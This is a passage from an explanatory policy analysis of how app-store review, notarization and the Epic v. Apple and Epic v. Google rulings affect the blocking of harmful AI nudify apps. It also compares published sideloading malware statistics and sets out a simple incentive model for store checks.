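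Apple can also close the developer's account, which affects everything the developer makes. In March 2024 it closed the account that Epic's Swedish subsidiary needed to open a marketplace, then restored it two days later after the Commission began asking questions. Most developers can't count on a regulator stepping in. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, Tsai (2026) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, on the case of an AI photo app's maker who lost an account for misleading behaviour. Apple's letter named no app, version or date. Shoemaker, now judging from outside the company, says that only Apple's fraud team used to close accounts on this ground, but that since mid-2026 reviewers have done it themselves with no apparent oversight. Apple closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year. If even 1% of those closures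 were mistakes, Apple wrongly closed nearly 2,000 accounts.

This is why rival developers object to notarization itself, as well as to Apple's fees. An alternative marketplace competes with the App Store, but Apple reviews the marketplace's own app, every app in it and every update, and can close their developers' accounts. Apple can benefit from this without refusing anyone, because a week's delay before a game's launch can be costly, and a developer who depends on Apple's goodwill may avoid challenging it. Some of the marked rules are also hard to call security measures, such as a ban on charging for built-in functions like the camera.

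Apple can argue that somebody has to check apps. An automated scan detects known threats, while a person can notice that a banking app doesn't come from the bank it claims to. That is a good reason to keep human review for impersonation and fraud, but a much weaker reason to let Apple judge the design of a competitor's buttons. The Commission could strike out the rules that protect Apple's business and keep the rest.

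Notarization's narrow scope also protects some developers. Apple removed the video archive Eyes Up under its rule against mean-spirited content, which isn't marked as applying to notarization, so in the EU or Japan the app could probably reach iPhones through an alternative marketplace. Its maker had no such option in the United States, where the dispute arose.

### One app on four routes

Suppose a company submits an AI photo editor that turns pictures of pets into oil paintings. Apple's reviewer tries it, gets a painting of a dog and approves the app. A month later the developer changes the server so that customers who arrive through certain advertisements can upload a photo of a woman and get back a nude picture of her. Everyone else still sees the pet editor, and Apple has no new version to review.

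On the App Store, customers see the new function, and the advertising company may too. The woman in the photograph finds out only if someone shows her the picture. Apple has customer reviews, refund requests and payment records, and it could retest the app if it thought to open it through the advertisement. Once Apple has evidence, it can remove the app and close the developer's account within days, but finding the evidence takes much longer. WIRED's investigation, which Tsai quotes, found that the network had been publishing disguised nudify apps for around a year. Tsai concludes that App Review can't defend against this tactic and can only punish it afterwards.

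If an app with a hidden nudify function is distributed through an alternative marketplace, the marketplace's operator receives the complaints. Apple can withdraw notarization because the developer hid a feature, and the operator can act under its own rules. AltStore, for example, reserves the right in its *App Guidelines* to block apps that don't meet its requirements, which include all of Apple's notarization rules. Either company could act within a day of a convincing report, but a small store has few customers to report anything, and each company may assume that the other is dealing with it. The developer could also announce the nudify function openly and submit a new version, which the App Store wouldn't allow. The app would then no longer deceive anyone, and Apple would lose its clearest ground for a block. The decision would fall mostly to the marketplace, unless Apple relied on the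 licence agreement or the ban on child exploitation.

When a developer distributes a harmful app from its own website, complaints go to the developer, who has good reason to ignore them. Apple can still withdraw notarization or close the account as quickly as it could for an app in a marketplace, but no marketplace operator is monitoring the app. Apple would probably hear about it from a journalist, a victim or the police, perhaps months later. Apple verifies the developer's identity at enrolment and checks the organisation's standing before allowing web distribution, which could help the police a good deal if the developer hasn't used a front company.

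The developer of a harmful AI app can offer the same service on an ordinary website that opens in Safari, without an app, a signature or an Apple account. Apple checks nothing and has nothing to withdraw. The hosting company, the payment processor and the advertising company can each see part of the business, and any of them could cut it off within hours of a complaint. Some will, but the developer can move to a less careful host and a new address the next day. Apple recommends this route to developers who dislike its terms, saying "there is always the open Internet".

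A developer who loses one route can switch to another without rebuilding anything, because all four lead to the same server. Losing the App Store would still hurt the developer, since most customers look there and paying is easiest there. Blocking the app also doesn't affect pictures that people have already made. Only the developer or the companies that supply its model and hosting can stop the service on every route at once, by switching off the function on the server.

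## What do the Epic v. Apple and Epic v. Google rulings change for safety review?

In the United States, the developer in that example has only two of the four routes to an iPhone, the App Store and the web. Epic asked for rival stores in its lawsuit against Apple, but it won only on payments, so the case did not add the other routes. The order in Epic's separate case against Google does cover app stores, so the two cases have very different effects on a store's power to keep out a harmful AI app.

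Both cases began on 13 August 2020, when Epic switched on a hidden payment option in its game Fortnite that let players pay Epic directly and avoid the stores' commission. Apple's reviewers had approved that version without noticing the option, because Epic activated it from its own servers afterwards. The makers of disguised nudify apps later used a similar trick. Apple and Google removed Fortnite within hours, and Epic sued both companies that day.

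### What Epic won against Apple

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried the Apple case without a jury and ruled in September 2021. She rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, from a later stage of the dispute, reproduces the main part of her injunction, which bars Apple from "prohibiting developers from" putting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" in their apps that lead customers to other ways of paying. The injunction covers every developer with an app on the US App Store. An appeals court upheld the injunction in April 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal in January 2024.

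The injunction does not require Apple to allow sideloading or rival stores, or to change how it reviews apps. It does nothing for a developer whose app Apple rejects, because the right to include a payment link helps only developers whose apps are in the store.

### How Apple's security defence worked

American courts judge most business restrictions under the "rule of reason", which asks whether a restriction does competition more harm than good. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the test has four steps:

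1. The plaintiff shows that the restriction substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The company shows that the restriction also helps competition in some way.
3. The plaintiff shows that the company could get the same benefit with a less restrictive rule.
4. If the plaintiff can't do that, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

Security fits awkwardly into the second step, since making a phone safer doesn't obviously make the market more competitive. Apple argued that it competes with Android by being closed. Some buyers want a phone on which one company checks everything, it said, and others want more freedom, so forcing Apple to open up would leave buyers with less choice. Both courts accepted this argument. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell summarises the trial court as finding that Apple's reasons were genuine, not a pretext.

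Apple therefore only had to show that its closed system offers a real security benefit that customers value, which is much easier than proving that App Review catches most dangerous apps.

The trial judge considered how well app review works. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), she distinguished security in a "narrow" sense, roughly protection from malware and similar attacks, from a broader sense that includes privacy and quality. She found "little dispute" that completely unrestricted sideloading would lead to more malware, as quoted by MacStories, a site about Apple software. She credited the App Store with improving security in the narrow sense, mainly by stopping social engineering, which means tricking people into installing something harmful or handing over a password.

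But she also found that Apple could separate reviewing apps from selling them. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had testified that Apple could review an app and then hand it back to its developer to distribute elsewhere. By her findings, the security benefit came mostly from the review and much less from Apple's monopoly on distribution.

The courts' findings are of limited use in the argument over AI apps, because they concern dangers to the phone's owner and the Apple trial took place in 2021, before AI image generators were widely available. Apple can fairly cite the ruling as evidence that central review reduces malware, but it has no bearing on whether reviewers can judge what a remote model does with a photograph of someone else.

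### Why notarization failed as an alternative

Epic pointed out that Apple already had less restrictive systems, namely its exception for businesses' in-house apps and notarization on the Mac.

To win at the third step, Epic had to show that its alternative would be "virtually as effective" as Apple's rule without significantly higher costs. It failed for two main reasons.

The first was that Mac notarization relies on an automated scan. The judge had credited human reviewers with catching deceptive apps, so a system without them would lose part of the benefit. Epic replied that Apple could add human review to notarization.

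The second was that Epic hadn't worked out that version in enough detail. Apple also used its restrictions to collect payment for developers' use of its technology, and Epic did not explain how Apple would be paid if developers could distribute apps through other channels. The appeal opinion, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2023), found legal errors in the trial ruling, including in how the judge had defined the market, but held that they did not change the outcome because Epic had still not proved its own market definition or a substantially less restrictive alternative.

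Critics disagree about why Epic lost to Apple. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* blames a demanding standard, noting that Apple already used a system like the one Epic proposed on its own computers. A commentary in the National Law Review says Epic was partly to blame and might have won if it had explained more fully how its alternative would work.

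Both criticisms have looked stronger since 2024, when Apple built roughly what Epic had described. Notarization on European iPhones combines an automated scan with a human reviewer, and Apple collects a commission on apps it doesn't distribute. So the system is feasible, and Apple can be paid for it. That doesn't prove notarization is virtually as effective as full App Review, and Apple would say that Hot Tub shows the opposite. But a plaintiff bringing the same case now could point to a working example with several years of evidence about malware and fraud.

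Much of the difference between American and European law is in who has to prove what. Under the rule of reason, Epic had to prove that a looser system would work nearly as well. Under the EU's DMA, Apple has to prove that each of its checks is strictly necessary. The evidence for most claims about app safety is thin, so the side that has to prove its claim will usually lose.

### From a 27% fee to the Supreme Court

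Once the injunction took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed payment links but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple usually took $3. On a purchase through a link, it took up to $2.70, and the developer also had to pay a card processor, so using links saved developers almost nothing. Apple also restricted where links could appear, how they looked and what they said, and it showed a full-page warning to anyone who tapped a link.

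Tsai (2025), in *Testimony on External Purchase Fee and Scare Screens*, collects reports from the hearings that followed. Phil Schiller, who oversees the App Store, testified that he had initially opposed the fee on external purchases, partly because it could turn Apple into "some kind of collection agency". Court documents showed that Apple had analysed how many customers would give up during the "less seamless experience" of paying outside the app, and used this to estimate when developers would go back to Apple's payment system.

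On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. According to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling*, she concluded that Apple had violated the text and spirit of the injunction, and she barred it from taking any commission on linked purchases in the United States. She also referred the matter to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt.

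A warning screen can be useful when someone is about to type card details into an unfamiliar site, but the judge found that Apple had designed this one at least partly to keep customers paying through Apple. Her contempt order, reproduced in an appendix to a court filing (Apple, 2026), quotes an Apple employee who preferred the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". She limited the screen to a neutral message that the user is leaving for another company's site.

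The appeals court upheld most of the *Epic v. Apple* ruling on 11 December 2025. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds Ruling in Epic v. Apple* notes that the court affirmed the decisions on message screens and on links that take a logged-in customer straight to a product page. The court found the total ban on commissions too broad and sent that question back to the trial judge, along with some of the limits on how Apple may control links. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), the court suggested that Apple could charge for what it needs to spend on outside links, but not for the security and privacy features of its own payment system.

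The fee was still in dispute in late 2026. In August, after failing to delay the proceedings, Apple proposed 15% for most apps and 5% for small developers (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee*). Apple acknowledged that a fee based only on the direct costs of links would be zero, but argued that this ignored the value it provides. The parties then disputed how Apple had arrived at its numbers (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee*). Agreed search terms turned up 122,884 documents, and Epic complained in November that Apple had withheld more than 99% of them. No court seems to have approved a fee yet, so Apple apparently still charges nothing on linked purchases in the US.

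On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on one question: whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction doesn't mention the conduct at issue (*Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Apple stresses that the original order didn't mention commissions. Epic replies that the appeals court also found a violation of the text, because Apple's fee was so high that it effectively prohibited links. The Supreme Court declined to consider Apple's other question, about whether an injunction that Epic won alone should protect every developer.

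Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*), as have Spotify and Microsoft. Technology trade associations support Apple, arguing among other things that the orders interfere with Apple's speech by dictating how it may present other companies' content. The court has scheduled the argument for 11 January 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court, *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027*).

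If Apple wins, the court could overturn the limits on Apple's warnings along with the contempt finding, and Apple could try to bring back the full-page screen. The 2021 injunction would remain in force. Whoever wins, Apple will be as free as before to refuse an app.

### What payment links can change for users

When a customer pays through Apple, the developer never sees the card number. Apple decides on refunds, lists the customer's subscriptions in one place, and can ask a parent to approve a child's purchase. When the customer follows a link to pay outside the app, the developer or its payment processor handles these tasks, and the customer may have to rely on the card company if something goes wrong.

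A scam app can send people to a payment page that Apple doesn't control. Many developers will use a large payment company that has its own fraud checks, so the fraud risk is greatest with little-known developers.

**Refunds.** Honest developers may well be more generous than Apple. Dishonest ones will ignore the request, and Apple can't return money it never handled.

Websites don't send a child's purchase to a parent's phone for approval, though the child still needs a card or some other way to pay. Apple's own protection also has gaps, such as the missing alerts for gift-card purchases in the Tech Transparency Project's test. In the EU, Apple has blocked purchase links for users under 13. The American injunction has no exception for children, and it's unclear how far Apple could go in adding one. But Apple has long required apps in its Kids category to put outside links and purchases behind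 a check that a parent has to pass.

The litigation has mostly been about price, so there is little public evidence on whether fraud or refund disputes have risen since developers began using free links.

When a nudify app sells through payment links, Apple loses refund requests and payment records that could help it notice when the app does something other than advertised. The revenue estimates in the watchdogs' reports would also become less reliable, since spending on a developer's website presumably doesn't show up in app-store data. But Apple has less reason to tolerate a profitable app that breaks its rules if it takes no commission on the app's sales, and a payment company that dislikes the business can refuse to serve it.

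A payment link doesn't help such an app get into the store. The injunction covers links to "purchasing mechanisms", so it doesn't clearly protect a link that leads to a forbidden function. If a photo editor's "buy" button opened a web page that digitally undresses people in photos, Apple could treat this as a hidden feature and remove the app.

### The Google order reaches distribution

In December 2023, a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly over Android apps, and Judge James Donato set the remedy in October 2024.

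Apple won and Google lost, even though Android already allowed sideloading and iPhones did not. A judge decided Apple's case and a jury decided Google's, and they used different definitions of the market. The evidence about Google's conduct was also worse. Ars Technica, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*, reports that Google discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling rival stores and tried to hide this. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so nobody knows how much weight they gave to Google's argument that its restrictions protected users. Google argued on appeal that Apple's victory should have prevented Epic from defining the market differently, but the court rejected this argument and upheld the injunction in July 2025 (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, 2025). The rulings suggest that a company designing a new platform may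 be legally safer keeping it closed from the start than opening it and then discouraging competitors.

Two of Google's duties bear on safety review, and both apply only in the United States, for three years.

First, Google has to let rival stores offer the apps in Google Play's catalogue, except those whose developers opt out. If a rival store doesn't have its own copy of an app, Google Play handles the download. A new store can then offer popular apps from its first day without having to persuade thousands of developers to sign up.

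Catalogue access doesn't help an app that Google has refused, because the app isn't in the catalogue. If Google removes a nudify app from Play, the app should also disappear from the listings that rival stores take from the catalogue. But a nudify app that gets past Google's reviewers will appear in those stores automatically, unless the developer opts out or the stores do their own checks.

Google's second duty is to carry rival stores inside Google Play, and this one weakens its power to block apps. Android users could already download another store from the web, but they had to find it and change a setting first. Now they can get it from Google Play. The rival store may carry apps that Google rejected, and Google can't remove those by changing its own listings.

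Donato's order lets Google take reasonable measures to check that rival stores and the apps in them are technically safe and don't offer anything illegal. These checks have to be comparable to the ones Google uses for apps on Play. If someone challenges a requirement, Google has to prove that it is strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. The order also provides for a three-person technical committee to handle disputes. Epic and Google each choose one member, and those two choose the third.

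If a rival store offered through Play listed an app that undresses people in photographs, Google could fairly argue that a comparable check would exclude it, because Google bans such apps from Play. The store could reply that a ban on content isn't strictly necessary for security. Google's position would be strongest where the service is illegal under state or federal law. It would be weaker for a general image editor with poor filters, because Google tends to leave those on Play and could hardly require a rival to be stricter.

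### A settlement that came and went

The injunction nearly didn't take effect in this form, because in November 2025 Epic and Google asked Donato to replace it with a settlement. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that the settlement would have given developers more freedom to distribute apps and take payments outside Play, but would not have required Google to carry rival stores in Play. Google also promised a programme called Registered App Stores, which makes it easier to install stores that meet its conditions. The settlement came alongside an $800 million business partnership between the two companies.

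Donato was sceptical, as was the MIT economist Nancy Rose, who analysed the deal for the court. She thought it was unlikely to help rival stores overcome Google Play's advantage in time. Stores need many apps to attract users and many users to attract developers, so it's very hard for a small store to catch up.

The companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026. Google said it didn't want to prolong the uncertainty and would continue its plans for the rest of the world, including Registered App Stores. It began carrying rival stores in the US on 22 July and charges each one $5,000 a year for "security and policy reviews". According to Tsai's post, approved stores have to block malware, respect intellectual property, and let users update and uninstall apps. The Supreme Court appeal had already been dismissed, so the terms are no longer in dispute, and Donato asked for monthly progress reports,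 according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

*Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first public check on Google, a hearing on 13 August at which Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps". The results included Walmart but no rival app store. Google had also put an extra "View" step before the install button and added an "are you looking for" banner, which Donato said had "no purpose whatsoever". He gave Google a week to fix these problems.

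Neither the extra tap nor the banner warned users of any danger, though some coverage called them warning screens. The hearing therefore doesn't settle whether Google could show a real warning, for example that a store has repeatedly distributed malware. Google would have a much better case for that if it could support the claim and held its own store to the same standard.

The commentator John Gruber guesses that most big developers will opt out of catalogue access, except possibly those that make games. If he is right, rival stores would have less to offer, so the apps that Google refuses would reach fewer people through them.

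### What each company can still block

| In the United States | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Can it refuse an app in its own store? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it let users install rival stores? | No | Yes, and it must offer them through Google Play |
| Does a refusal keep the app off the phone? | Almost always, though the service can still run on a website | No, because a rival store or the developer's website can supply it |
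| What happens when it removes an app? | New users can't get it | It leaves Play and any borrowed listings, but not stores with their own copy |
| Can it check apps in rival stores? | The question doesn't arise | Yes, with measures that it can show are strictly necessary |
| Must it allow links to outside payment? | Yes | Yes |
| Where the case stands in December 2026 | Supreme Court argument on 11 January 2027, fee undecided | Rival stores in Play since 22 July, under court monitoring |

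An American who wants to keep a nudify app off iPhones can therefore still ask Apple alone, because removing an app from the App Store ends new iPhone installs, as it did for ICEBlock. The drawback is that Apple can also remove lawful apps under government pressure, and the Epic v. Apple ruling doesn't help their developers. Asking Google to remove an app achieves less on Android, because a rival store could keep carrying it. A rival store could also keep carrying an app like ICEBlock or Eyes Up after Google had dropped it.

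In practice the difference is still small, because Android users already had other ways to install apps and most of them stayed with Google Play. It will grow only if rival stores attract many users, and they have limited time to do so because Google's duties to share its catalogue and carry other stores expire after three years. A store that wants to last beyond that has to sign up its own developers before then and review their apps itself.

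## Are apps installed from outside the official stores more dangerous?

Apps from outside the official stores are, on average, more likely to contain ordinary malware. An app installed from a web link or a message is considerably more likely to be malicious than one from Google Play, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Published figures range from about twice the risk to more than 90 times, largely because they count different things. Almost all of the evidence comes from Android, and none of it covers harmful AI apps.

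### Google's ratio

In March 2025 Google said it had found "over 50 times more Android malware" from internet sources such as browsers and messaging apps than on Google Play, according to 9to5Google (2025). Frey repeated the figure that August when announcing developer verification. By March 2026 a Google product director had raised it to over 90 times in a post (Forsythe (2026), *Android developer verification*). None of the three announcements included a method, a time period or the totals behind the ratio.

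"More malware" could mean that more malicious apps exist, that people install them more often, or that any one install is more likely to be malicious. Google's other figures make the first reading unlikely. Google says that Play Protect, the scanner built into Android, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. If Google Play had a ninetieth as many, it would have about 300,000, nearly a tenth of the 3.2 million apps that Keating, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) counted there in 2022 and 2023 in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall*. Google is unlikely to have meant that, so it was probably comparing installs or rates, but this is a guess that Google could easily confirm or correct.

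The rise from 50 to 90 is also hard to interpret. Malware outside Google Play may have grown, or Google may have become better at finding it after extending its fraud protection to 185 markets in 2025. Forsythe also wrote "sideloaded sources" where Frey had written "internet-sideloaded sources", so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Google identifies the malware on both sides of the ratio, and an app that fooled its reviewers may fool its scanner too, so its count for Google Play is probably too low. The 2025 figure is also for apps from browsers and messaging apps, the riskiest way to get software. We can learn little from it about rival stores that check their apps, which are the main thing the DMA and the Epic order promote.

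In its Android security report for 2018, Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and eight times as often on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. The rate in the second group was therefore about 0.6%, meaning Google found no such apps on more than 99% of those devices.

### Risk per installation and total harm

The invented figures below show how one set of facts can support very different headlines.

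| Illustrative year | Official store | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| All installs | 950 million | 50 million |
| Different malicious apps | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Installs of malicious apps | 950,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance that an install is malicious | 0.1% | 1% |

There are 50 times as many malicious apps outside the official store as in it, but the chance that an install is malicious is only ten times higher. The chance per install is the more relevant figure for someone choosing where to get an app. The official store still accounts for almost twice as many malicious installs, because 19 in 20 installs happen there. At ten times the risk, other sources cause more total harm only if they supply more than one install in eleven.

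Official stores can distribute malware too. According to Netcraft's *What Apple Is Afraid of*, 128 million people downloaded apps infected with the XcodeGhost malware from Apple's App Store in 2015. Few obscure download sites could reach that many people.

A lawmaker deciding whether to open phones to other app sources also needs to know how much harm would come from the installs that would move. If 100 million installs shifted from the official store to the other sources and the rates in the table held, malicious installs would rise from 1.45 million to 2.35 million. If they shifted to a new store that screened apps as effectively as the official one, the total would stay the same.

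### What 12 million phones recorded

Data exist on both the risk and the volume of installs from outside the official stores, but they are old. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), by Platon Kotzias and colleagues, used a security company's logs from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The logs usually showed which program had installed each app. The researchers looked up app files on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and called a file unwanted if at least four engines flagged it. "Unwanted" therefore covers aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

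| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the source's app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative Android stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Files that users mostly installed by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

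Google Play had the lowest rate of any large source and still delivered two-thirds of the unwanted installs.

Kotzias and colleagues describe alternative stores as five times riskier than Google Play, based on the last column, which counts each app file once however many people installed it. Risk per install can be compared by dividing a source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs. By that measure, alternative stores were only about 2.4 times as risky as Google Play, and files installed by hand were about 19 times as risky. The logs don't record where people got those files, but many presumably came from websites and messages, so the browser row probably understates web downloads. If so, a large ratio like Google's is believable for web downloads.

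The alternative stores also differed so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them. Unwanted files made up 0.7% of files from Amazon's store and 0.9% from the phone maker Vivo's, barely worse than Google Play. They made up 10.5% of files from Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7% from Huawei's.

The phones in the study belonged to one security company's customers, mostly in North America, Europe, India and Japan, with few in Indonesia or Nigeria. VirusTotal reports covered only 13% of the app files, so the study missed some unwanted apps. Google has also tightened its scanning a good deal since 2019.

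Newer figures suggest that the answer depends on the kind of harm. Google reported in its review of 2024 that more than 95% of installs from major malware families linked to financial fraud came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers. If those sources supplied a tenth of all Android installs, a generous estimate, each install from them would be about 170 times as likely to be such malware as an install from elsewhere. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) argues that Google should worry more about malware on Google Play, which has already exposed millions of people. That's probably right for nuisance software, but if Google's 95% figure is accurate, it is wrong for financial fraud malware.

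### Forty parental control apps

The closest recent comparison to harmful AI apps involves apps that parents use to monitor children's phones. In both cases, the person who installs the app may not be the one it harms. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 of these monitoring apps from Google Play with 20 available only elsewhere.

To find the sideloaded apps, the researchers read the first 60 results for each of 15 web searches that a parent might try. They found 44 Android apps that were not on Google Play and kept the 20 whose websites ranked as the most popular. They chose the 20 store apps mostly by number of downloads. Between May and November 2024, they installed each app, used the phone for about half an hour, and examined the app's code, privacy policy and network traffic.

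| Finding | 20 sideloaded apps | 20 Google Play apps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
| Apps that disguised their name | 17 | 0 |
| Apps without the features specific to parental control, such as time limits | 5 | 0 |
| Average number of trackers | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Three of the sideloaded apps sent data without standard encryption, and two of those sent sensitive data in plain text. Seventeen told the parent to switch off Google Play Protect. Twelve advertised that they could monitor dating apps, which are for adults, so some of the customers were probably spying on partners. Eight matched known signs of stalkerware, which is software for secretly monitoring someone else's phone. (The abstract of the published version by Maier and colleagues gives nine.)

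The Google Play apps did worse on trackers. The test for stalkerware is rough, and it also flagged Life360, a family location app with more than 100 million downloads on Google Play, because the list it uses doesn't separate stalkerware from apps that people can misuse. The researchers ran the sideloaded apps on simulated phones with Android 12 and the store apps on a real phone with Android 9, which could affect some of the technical results but can't explain why 17 apps had names like "System Service" or "WiFi Service".

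The study covered only 20 popular apps on each side, so it can't give a rate for sideloaded apps in general. But it shows that a store's rules about behaviour can make a visible difference. Google Play prohibits disguised apps, and the researchers found none there.

### Does the route cause the harm?

A higher rate of bad apps outside the official store doesn't prove that moving an honest user or developer there would cause harm. People who sideload often want something the store doesn't offer, such as a paid app for free. *ModZoo* (2024), a study of altered Android apps, found that they were ten times more likely than the official versions to be marked as malicious. Installing a bank's app from the bank's own website is much less risky, but it also counts as sideloading.

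Other people sideload because a scammer on the phone tells them to. For this reason, Android now prevents users from switching off Play Protect during a call. Sideloading clearly helps the scammer, though without it the scammer might ask for a bank transfer instead.

Who sideloads also varies by country. Sideloading is ordinary in China, where Google Play is restricted and alternative stores are popular, but in Germany it may be limited to a minority with unusual tastes in apps. A global average mixes these groups, along with differences in phones and in how much crime targets each country.

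Bad apps also collect outside the official store because the official store rejects them. Maier and colleagues came across two parental control products whose parent app was on Google Play but whose child app was available only from the company's website. If the store became stricter, it would push out more such apps, and apps from outside would look more dangerous even if nobody was any less safe. If Google blocked installation from outside the store, some of these developers would give up, but others would disguise their apps and submit them to Google Play, as the makers of hidden nudify apps did.

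Banned apps can also remain available outside the official stores. Keating and colleagues studied seven websites that copy and redistribute Android apps and found more than 10 million apps that were not on Google Play. Some are just old, but the sites seem to keep many apps after Google removes them, possibly including malware. The study counted listed apps rather than infections, so it doesn't show how many people install the removed apps.

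### What has happened on iPhones

iPhone owners in the EU, Japan and Brazil can now install rival stores, according to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*, but nobody appears to have published a malware rate for any of them. Epic, AltStore PAL, Aptoide and at least three others were distributing iPhone apps by February 2026, according to *iOS alternative app stores go live in EU and Japan* (2026), while Setapp had left the EU market, blaming Apple's complicated terms.

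Apple could count cases of malware and fraud more easily than anyone, using its notarization records. But its September 2025 statement, *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users*, contains no such count, though it came 18 months after the EU opening in March 2024. Apple complains there about Hot Tub and about gambling apps reaching iPhones in places that prohibit them. On scams and malware, it describes what happens "on other mobile platforms" and predicts that Europeans are now more likely to suffer the same.

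Apple may be right, but Android is weak evidence for its prediction. Android users can install files that no reviewer has seen, which notarization prevents in the approved iPhone marketplaces. Apple's earlier figure of "15–47x more infections", from *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps*, has a similar problem because it compares Android phones with iPhones, which differ in more than where their apps come from.

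Some studies of sideloaded iPhone apps look more alarming, but those apps were installed by a different route. In early 2024, before the EU marketplaces opened, Netcraft, a security firm that sells takedown services, downloaded 350 iPhone apps from unofficial websites and judged 14 of them (4%) malicious. Many such sites offered altered copies of YouTube, WhatsApp and other popular apps, which people installed by misusing tools Apple provides for developers. Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, later warned about a similar service called Flekst0re. According to heise's *iOS: Security researchers warn of third-party app store "Flekst0re"*, the service misused certificates meant for companies' in-house apps, and Jamf used it, as a demonstration, to distribute a doctored WhatsApp that could forward a user's chats.

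Apple never notarized any of these apps, so they aren't evidence against the approved marketplaces. Unofficial iPhone downloads also existed before the DMA and work outside Europe. Netcraft suggested an indirect risk, that publicity about legal alternatives would lead curious users to illegitimate ones, but there seem to be no data on whether that happened.

A modest audit would help a lot. If a security firm tested 350 notarized apps from the approved marketplaces and found no malware, the share of such apps containing malware would very probably be below 1%. That share could still be higher than the App Store's, so a larger study would be better. Researchers could also compare how fraud reports from iPhone owners changed after March 2024 in the EU and in Switzerland, since Apple didn't have to open up in Switzerland.

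### The missing comparison for AI apps

No published study compares harmful AI apps across these routes. The Tech Transparency Project tested apps only from the two official stores, and the studies above counted malware, stalkerware and advertising software. The ratios from those studies don't apply to nudify apps, which their scanners weren't built to find.

The difference in risk between official and outside sources could well be smaller for nudify apps than for malware, since both official stores have carried many nudify apps. But an app that openly advertises undressing people can't stay long in an official store, so such apps may become concentrated outside the official stores, as disguised monitoring apps did on Android.

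To find out, researchers would need:

- **A fair sample.** They would test a random sample of photo and video apps from each source in the same way.
- **Usage.** Install counts or numbers of active users for each source would turn the share of bad apps into a risk per install and a total.
- **Server records.** A nudify service's server logs might show which route each request came through. Prosecutors could obtain these logs in a criminal case, and a count of images made would measure harm better than downloads do.
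- **Records from before and after a removal.** If requests to the server fell by 80% when Apple or Google removed the app and stayed low, the removal would have prevented a lot of harm. If they recovered within a fortnight because customers had moved to the website or a sideloaded copy, it would have prevented very little.

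## Does competition between app stores weaken or strengthen safety?

Nobody has compared harmful AI apps across stores, so the argument over competition mostly rests on incentives. Opponents of opening up app stores expect rival stores to win business by admitting apps that others refuse. Supporters say a store without rivals has little reason to check apps carefully. Each side is probably right about a different kind of harm. Competition should improve checks for malware and scams if customers can tell which store let them down, but it gives stores little reason to protect people who don't use an app but whose photos are used in it.

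### What a store gains by checking an app

Suppose a store is deciding whether to check a new app. Checking pays when

p × (R + L − c) > k

where k is the cost of the check and p is the chance that the app is harmful. If the store lists a harmful app, it loses R in refunds and departing customers, pays L in fines or damages, and earns c in commission. This simple model assumes that a check always finds the problem and that the store cares only about money.

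The figures below are invented. One app in 100 is harmful, and a check costs $20.

| Situation | R | L | c | Gain from checking | Does the store check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, one store | $10,000 | 0 | $3,000 | $70 | Yes |
| Malware, rival stores, customers know which store to blame | $20,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $190 | Yes |
| Malware, rival stores, customers can't tell | $2,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $10 | No |
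| Nudify app, one store | $1,000 | 0 | $3,000 | −$20 | No |
| Nudify app, rival stores | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | No |
| Nudify app, rival stores, legal penalty | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $50 | Yes |

In the malware rows, competition lowers the commission and makes it easier for customers to leave. That strengthens the store's motive to check apps, but only if customers can trace the harm to the store. With a nudify app, the customer is satisfied and the victim may never have used the store. A store with no competitors would then prefer not to know about the harm, even if checking were free. Competition reduces the profit from not checking, but it takes a penalty or bad publicity to make checking worthwhile.

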